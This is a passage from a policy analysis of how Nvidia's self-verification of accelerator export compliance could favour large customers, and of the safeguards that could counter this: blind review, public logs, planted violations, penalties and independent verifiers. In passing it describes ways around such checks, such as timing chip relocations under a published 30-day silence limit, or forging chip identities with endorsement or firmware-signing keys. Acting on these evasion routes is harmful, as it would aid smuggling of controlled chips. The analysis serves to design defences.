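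The committee does fairly well by the Justice Department's criteria. Its members are all independent directors, who can meet without management and hire outside experts. But the committee only has to meet once a quarter, and Nvidia expects to sell about $130bn of products this quarter, so somebody else will have to decide most cases.

The compliance officer's position is weaker than in the first plan, but it isn't unusual. The department's examples of an independent compliance function include one that reports to the chief executive, the board or both. Reporting to Huang also has an advantage. If he still didn't know in November 2025 that Megaspeed was on the "no sell" list, an officer who briefed him every week could have kept him from vouching for the company.

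The compliance officer's independence depends more on who can dismiss the officer and set the officer's pay than on direct access to the board. In its proxy statement, Nvidia (2026) says that Huang recommends the other top executives' pay to the board's compensation committee. If he also recommends the compliance officer's pay, direct access to the board won't provide much protection. The export-control committee could fix this by requiring that it approve the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal.

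That would still depend on directors willing to overrule Huang. The board reinstated him days after its chair said it "does not intend" to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). President Trump claimed he had convinced the directors. They may have had good reasons, but the episode doesn't suggest they would easily resist pressure over a large customer.

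### Pay that doesn't depend on sales

Nvidia rewards its top executives for selling more chips. Their cash bonuses for fiscal 2026 depended on revenue, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), including the bonus of Tim Teter, the general counsel who put Megaspeed on that list. The following year's plan also uses revenue goals and sets a target bonus of $4m for Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia sets $4 million target cash bonus for CEO Huang* (2026).

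Nvidia's executive bonuses for fiscal 2026 were set to double as revenue rose from $130bn to $160bn, so a $6bn order within that range was worth a fifth of an executive's target bonus. Revenue reached $215.9bn, so losing that order would not have reduced bonuses. Huang's bonus is also trivial next to his shares. He holds about 3.6% of the company, so at a valuation of $4.5 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price would cost him about $1.6bn. Sales-based pay probably has more influence on people below him, who own too little of Nvidia to lose much from a scandal.

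The staff who judge compliance could receive bonuses for accuracy, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Salespeople's incentives are harder to change, because a company can hardly stop paying them to sell. But Nvidia's board could lower their sales targets by the amount of revenue lost through an adverse finding. It did something similar for executives when it arranged for their highest revenue goal to fall automatically from $190bn to $160bn if the US government tightened controls on the H20 chip, so that they wouldn't lose pay over a decision they couldn't control.

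The best evidence on separating reviewers' pay from sales comes from Wall Street. In 2003, ten investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4bn over claims that their analysts had praised the shares of companies that gave the banks other business. The settlement barred the banks from tying analysts' pay to that business and put barriers between the analysts and the department that handled it. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts at banks with ties to a company were afterwards no more likely than other analysts to recommend its shares, but were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations. At a chipmaker, separating pay this way might also do more to prevent false assurances than to produce adverse findings.

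### Barriers between checking and selling

An information barrier between the sales team and the people who judge customers' compliance has to work in both directions. It should keep verification data from the sales team, which could use it in negotiations, and sales forecasts from the people judging compliance, so that expected revenue is less likely to influence their decisions.

A complete barrier between sales and verification staff would ruin the check, though. Nvidia missed 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips because its list of the company's purchases was incomplete, so verification staff need better sales records than Nvidia had then. They need each chip's identifier, buyer and delivery date, but not its price or the customer's plans for next year. Salespeople also need a way to pass on suspicions, since they are often the first to notice when a small company orders far too many chips.

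Nvidia announced on 30 November that its expanded compliance programmes would allow "deep integration" with sales and finance teams, among others. That could mean salespeople learn to recognise suspicious orders, which would be useful, or that they can look up a customer's utilisation before negotiating a price. An outside auditor could tell which by checking records of who opened the Fleet Intelligence data. Without such an audit, customers have to trust that the barrier works, and Amazon's staff reportedly got around a similar rule by using aggregated data.

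### A published appraisal policy

A published policy would limit the chipmaker's discretion in judging compliance. It would set how long a chip may go without reporting, how many slow replies in a row trigger an inquiry, how long old firmware remains acceptable, what evidence an operator must give to support an explanation, and who can approve an exception. TechRadar reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties for its new checks. If Nvidia excused a chip that hadn't reported for 60 days, outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether its rules allowed that.

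Publishing the policy helps because critics can object to it, as they could when Intel's published dates showed a one-year grace period. But smugglers can also use a published policy to learn what they can get away with. If an inquiry starts after 30 days of silence, a smuggler can move a chip for 29 days and bring it back before an inspection. The chipmaker could publish the 30-day limit and also investigate a random sample of shorter silences. Phrases such as "adequate proof" would still leave room for discretion, so the chipmaker would have to publish examples of decided cases, with the names removed.

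### Hiding the customer's name

A chipmaker's staff can't favour a customer if they don't know whose case they are judging. One team would replace the operator's name with a code and remove addresses, order sizes and contact names. A second team would then decide, for example, whether a failed switch explains why 40 chips stopped reporting on the same evening. This addresses both motive and judgement, including biases the staff don't notice.

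Forensic science offers some evidence that irrelevant facts can sway experts. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had judged to match years earlier, and told them that the prints came from a notorious FBI misidentification. Four of the five changed their verdicts. Five people is a very small sample, and the hint was much cruder than knowing that a customer is important.

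Large customers' identities are the hardest to hide. If 4,000 chips in Johor stop reporting, anyone who follows the industry can guess who owns them. The first team could split the case into smaller groups of chips and name the region instead of the city, but staff might still recognise the customer.

The operator's name is sometimes relevant too, because the judge should know if, for example, the operator has given three false explanations before. The first team could pass on that history without the name, or the judge could write down a provisional verdict, then learn the name and explain any change. If a reviewer later found that verdicts mostly softened once judges saw a large customer's name, that would be good evidence of favouritism.

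### A public log of changes

A public log would record every change Nvidia makes to its reference values and certificate statuses, with the date and a stated reason. The log would be append-only, so Nvidia could add entries but couldn't alter or delete old ones without detection.

This works by combining the hashes of all the entries into one short value, which the log's operator signs and publishes. Changing any old entry would change that value. The operator can prove that a particular entry belongs to a log of a million entries by supplying only about 20 hashes. The operator could still show one log to BIS and another to everyone else, so outsiders have to compare the signed values they receive.

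Website certificates already work this way, and Google has used their logs to catch a dishonest or careless signer. In 2015 it noticed in a public log that a company owned by Symantec, then a major certificate issuer, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated itself and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more within minutes by searching the logs, and Symantec then found thousands. By late 2018 Google's browser had stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system. Outsiders could use a chipmaker's log to check the company's account of its own mistakes.

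A log helps mainly with self-review, and partly with judgement. It would reveal a firmware version that Nvidia approved quietly, or a "hold" that lasted 18 months. But leniency often means doing nothing, and a log records only actions, so it couldn't show that Nvidia should have revoked a certificate in March. It also wouldn't show whether an approved firmware version was any good.

### Letting someone else repeat the appraisal

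A second party can repeat an appraisal only if somebody keeps all its inputs: the chip's signed report, the nonce, the certificates and their status at the time, the reference values, the measured delays, the policy version and any explanation from the operator. Nvidia's pass-or-fail token isn't enough, because its newer formats leave out the values that didn't match.

Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. If a day's evidence from one chip took 20 kilobytes, 100,000 chips would produce 2 gigabytes a day, or about 730 gigabytes a year. Nvidia could publish a hash of each day's evidence. If it then removed an awkward report before an audit, the remaining evidence would no longer match the published hash.

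The two parties would compare their verdicts. They should agree every time on firmware, so even one disagreement would need an explanation. Honest people will sometimes disagree about missing chips and slow replies, so reviewers would have to look for a pattern. If Nvidia took the more lenient view in 18 of 20 disagreements about large customers but in only 10 of 20 about small ones, that would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of bias.

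Having a second party judge the same evidence provides a check on Nvidia's judgement. It partly addresses self-review because the second party sees any exception for a particular device. But both parties start from the same evidence, so if an operator never enrolled 500 of its chips, both will miss them. If both use Nvidia's reference values, they will also approve the same bad firmware. The second party could learn as much about the operator as Nvidia does, so it would need the same limits on how it uses the data.

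### Planting violations

BIS could create violations on purpose and see whether Nvidia reported them. Because BIS would know the right answer in each planted case, it could estimate how many violations Nvidia misses. Rechecking real cases, as the back-checks in Gujarat did, can't show this because nobody knows the true answer in every case.

American investigators have done something similar with export controls. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that it had set up a fake company and bought sensitive equipment from American suppliers, including parts that can help to detonate nuclear weapons. It then mailed dummy versions of some items abroad, and no one stopped them. For accelerators, BIS could buy a few servers through a front company, enrol them in Fleet Intelligence in Singapore and then move them to Hong Kong. A cooperative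 operator could also unplug some chips and give Nvidia a false excuse.

#### How many cases it takes

Let r be the share of violations that the verifier passes. If each planted case has the same independent chance of passing, the verifier catches all n of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance that at least one passes, which exposes the verifier, is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of exposure, n has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r), or roughly 3 ÷ r. If r is 10%, BIS needs 29 cases. If r is 1%, it needs 299. A few cases are usually enough to expose very poor checks. In 2015, undercover testers got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported.

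If a verifier catches all 29 planted violations, BIS can be fairly confident that r is below 10%, but not that it is zero. Buying 29 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $870,000. Buying 299 would cost about $9m, nearly 5% of BIS's 2025 budget. BIS could reuse or resell the chips, and unplugging chips that an operator already owns costs almost nothing.

#### Why each class of customer needs its own test

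Suppose Nvidia caught every violation by a small operator but passed 10% of violations by its largest customers. If BIS spread 29 planted cases in proportion to the number of operators, perhaps 28 would involve small operators and one a very large one. The chance of exposing Nvidia would be 10%. To raise it to 95%, BIS would need 29 cases among the largest customers. To test each of four customer classes to the same standard, it would need 116 cases in total.

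A missed case also doesn't prove favouritism, because honest verifiers make mistakes. BIS would have to show that Nvidia's miss rate differs between classes of customer. If Nvidia missed 5% of small operators' violations and 20% of large operators', BIS would need to plant about 75 violations in each class to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. BIS should also plant compliant cases, such as second-hand chips in good order, to find out whether Nvidia wrongly fails customers it has no reason to please.

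#### How the tests could fail

Planted cases work only if the verifier can't recognise them. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were in an emissions laboratory and ran more cleanly there. But planted cases can be convincing. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that analysts in Houston spotted only 51 of the 973 fake samples that managers slipped into ordinary casework between 2015 and 2018.

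Tests involving the largest customers are harder to disguise. BIS can invent a small reseller but not a company that buys 14% of Nvidia's output, so it would need a real customer to take part and hide the test from its main supplier, which the customer might not want to do. The formula can also mislead, because the cases may not be independent. If one manager excuses every silent chip in Malaysia but handles firmware strictly, 299 firmware tests won't expose those excuses. BIS therefore has to plant each kind of violation that a smuggler might try.

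### What the law could add

Huang told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the government (Huang). A law could require Nvidia to send BIS its verdicts on a fixed schedule, along with the signed reports, the delays, the list of chips that had stopped reporting and the operators' explanations. Nvidia could then no longer withhold a doubtful case by calling it unconfirmed. The requirement would address the conflict in Nvidia's judgement of compliance, but only if BIS has the people and software to review what it receives. It could also give the government sensitive data about foreign companies, and privacy techniques that hide a chip's identity would defeat part of its purpose.

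#### Penalties for leniency

Penalties can reduce the chipmaker's motive to be lenient. The easiest offence to prove would be departing from the published policy, because BIS wouldn't have to trace the chips to China. In the earlier shortage example, leniency saved the chipmaker about $0.4bn. If the chance of exposure were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $4bn to make leniency unprofitable. If planted cases and outside review raised that chance to 50%, a penalty of about $0.8bn would be enough. BIS has reached settlements of roughly that size before, so raising the chance of exposure is probably more realistic than imposing much larger fines.

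Penalising a chipmaker only for leniency would push it towards severity. If it can lose $1bn by passing a smuggler but nothing by failing an honest operator, it will fail every doubtful case. Operators would therefore need a right to see the evidence against them and to appeal to someone other than the chipmaker.

#### Protection for honest findings

A chipmaker that wrongly accuses a customer could face a lawsuit. Banks had the same worry about reporting suspicious payments, and American law now shields them from civil claims over those reports. A similar law could shield chipmakers and also limit the use of an adverse finding, if made promptly, as evidence against the chipmaker's own earlier sales. These protections would lower L in the payoff model. In the earlier example, removing L entirely would cut the break-even chance of exposure from 18% to 8%.

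The protection shouldn't cover what the chipmaker already knew when it made those sales, or a finding it made to punish a disloyal customer. The protection could also lead to too many reports. American banks file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year, and investigators can't examine all of them closely.

#### Rewards for whistleblowers

Some decisions leave records only with Nvidia and the favoured customer, so an employee may be the only person able to reveal them. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but warn that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A sales manager's instruction to one colleague to close a support ticket is harder to expose than a policy that 50 people have to follow.

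Rewards for whistleblowers seem to help. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

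The Justice Department has run a pilot programme of whistleblower awards, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Next Step in DOJ's Strategy* (2024). In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed rewards for reporting chip smuggling, worth 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, but Congress hadn't passed their bill by the end of that year. An informant would receive $30m to $90m from a fine the size of Seagate's $300m, which is enough to tempt most employees but also to attract false tips.

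#### Moving verification out of the company

The strongest remedy for the chipmaker's financial motive is to have someone who doesn't sell chips judge compliance. A subsidiary wouldn't solve the problem, because Nvidia would still own it and profit from the sales. An independent company could, if operators couldn't choose it and Nvidia couldn't dismiss it or withhold its fee. A compulsory levy could fund the company, just as a levy funds the body that inspects American auditors. A levy of 0.01% on Nvidia's data-centre sales in the October quarter would raise about $11m, or $43m a year if sales continued at that pace. That is more than three times the highest estimate for running the location servers.

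Separation would also help with information if Nvidia no longer received the telemetry. It would do less about self-review, since Nvidia would still write the firmware and publish the correct values. The new verifier would also have to ask Nvidia about unusual faults. If it hired mainly former Nvidia engineers who hoped to return, some of the old motive would remain.

BIS could run a verifier itself, or the law could require several verifiers to examine the same evidence. Either arrangement would need Nvidia's certificates and reference values, and BIS would face political and commercial pressures of its own. Several verifiers would help most if their interests differed, for example if one worked for BIS and another for the country where the chips were. A public authority would have to assign them, because operators would otherwise choose the most lenient. The law would also have to specify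 what happens when verifiers disagree. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which protects operators from a hostile verifier but lets a lenient one block enforcement.

### What the holder of the keys can still do

All of these procedures depend on signed reports coming from real chips. Whoever holds Nvidia's endorsement keys, which certify the keys inside its chips, could issue a certificate for a key stored on an ordinary server. That server could then answer every nonce and report perfect firmware. An operator could send 20 accelerators to China and keep 20 false identities running in Malaysia. Even the location check would pass, because the server would be in Malaysia. A second verifier would reach the same wrong verdict, and the raw evidence would look the same as a real chip's.

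Whoever signs the firmware has a similar power. They could release a version that skips a component when measuring the chip's software, or that reports a stored value instead of measuring. The chip would accept this version because its signature would be valid. A public log would show that the firmware had changed, but not what the change did.

Outsiders could make such abuse harder. They could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips the factory made, although somebody could still use the identities of scrapped chips. Independent engineers could review the source code and confirm that it produces the firmware Nvidia released. Nvidia could also split the signing key so that no party could use it alone. The internet's address system does something similar, requiring at least three of seven outside key-holders to take part when its operators use the master key.

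Other evidence doesn't have to rely on the chip's signature. Baker and colleagues describe power sensors and devices that intercept data passing between chips, which could reveal that accelerators reported as busy weren't there. They also list how to compare a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem. Many of these technologies don't exist yet, and each would add another supplier that somebody has to trust.

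A chipmaker that wanted to help a customer probably wouldn't forge a device, which is plainly criminal and leaves a false certificate behind. It could more easily accept a weak excuse, which looks like ordinary customer service. The keys are a greater concern if a thief, a bribed employee or a government uses them.

The table rates each safeguard by how much it could weaken each channel if it worked as intended. The ratings are rough, because nobody has tried most of these safeguards on accelerators.

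| Safeguard | Motive | Judgement | Information | Self-review | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line to independent directors | Some | Little | None | Little | The chief executive still controls the officer's pay or job |
| Pay that doesn't depend on sales | Some | Little | None | None | Staff still own shares and want to please colleagues |
| Barrier between verification and sales | Some | Little | Strong | None | Staff get around it and outsiders can't tell |
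| Published appraisal policy | Little | Strong | None | Some | Smugglers learn the limits, and vague terms remain |
| Hidden customer identity | Strong | Some | Some | None | Staff recognise the largest customers |
| Public append-only log | Little | Some | None | Some | It doesn't record inaction or show what firmware does |
| Kept evidence and repeat appraisal | Some | Strong | None | Some | Both parties lack the same evidence |
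| Planted cases | Some | Strong | None | Little | The verifier recognises them, or they miss a class of customer |
| Duty to report raw evidence | Some | Strong | None | Some | The regulator doesn't read it |
| Penalties for leniency | Strong | Little | None | Some | They are too small, or they encourage severity |
| Protection for good-faith findings | Some | Little | None | Some | The chipmaker reports everything, or uses it as cover |
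| Whistleblower rewards | Some | Some | Little | Some | Too few employees know |
| Separate verifier | Strong | Some | Strong | Little | It depends on Nvidia's expertise and reference values |
| Split signing keys | None | None | None | Some | The key-holders collude or approve firmware they don't understand |
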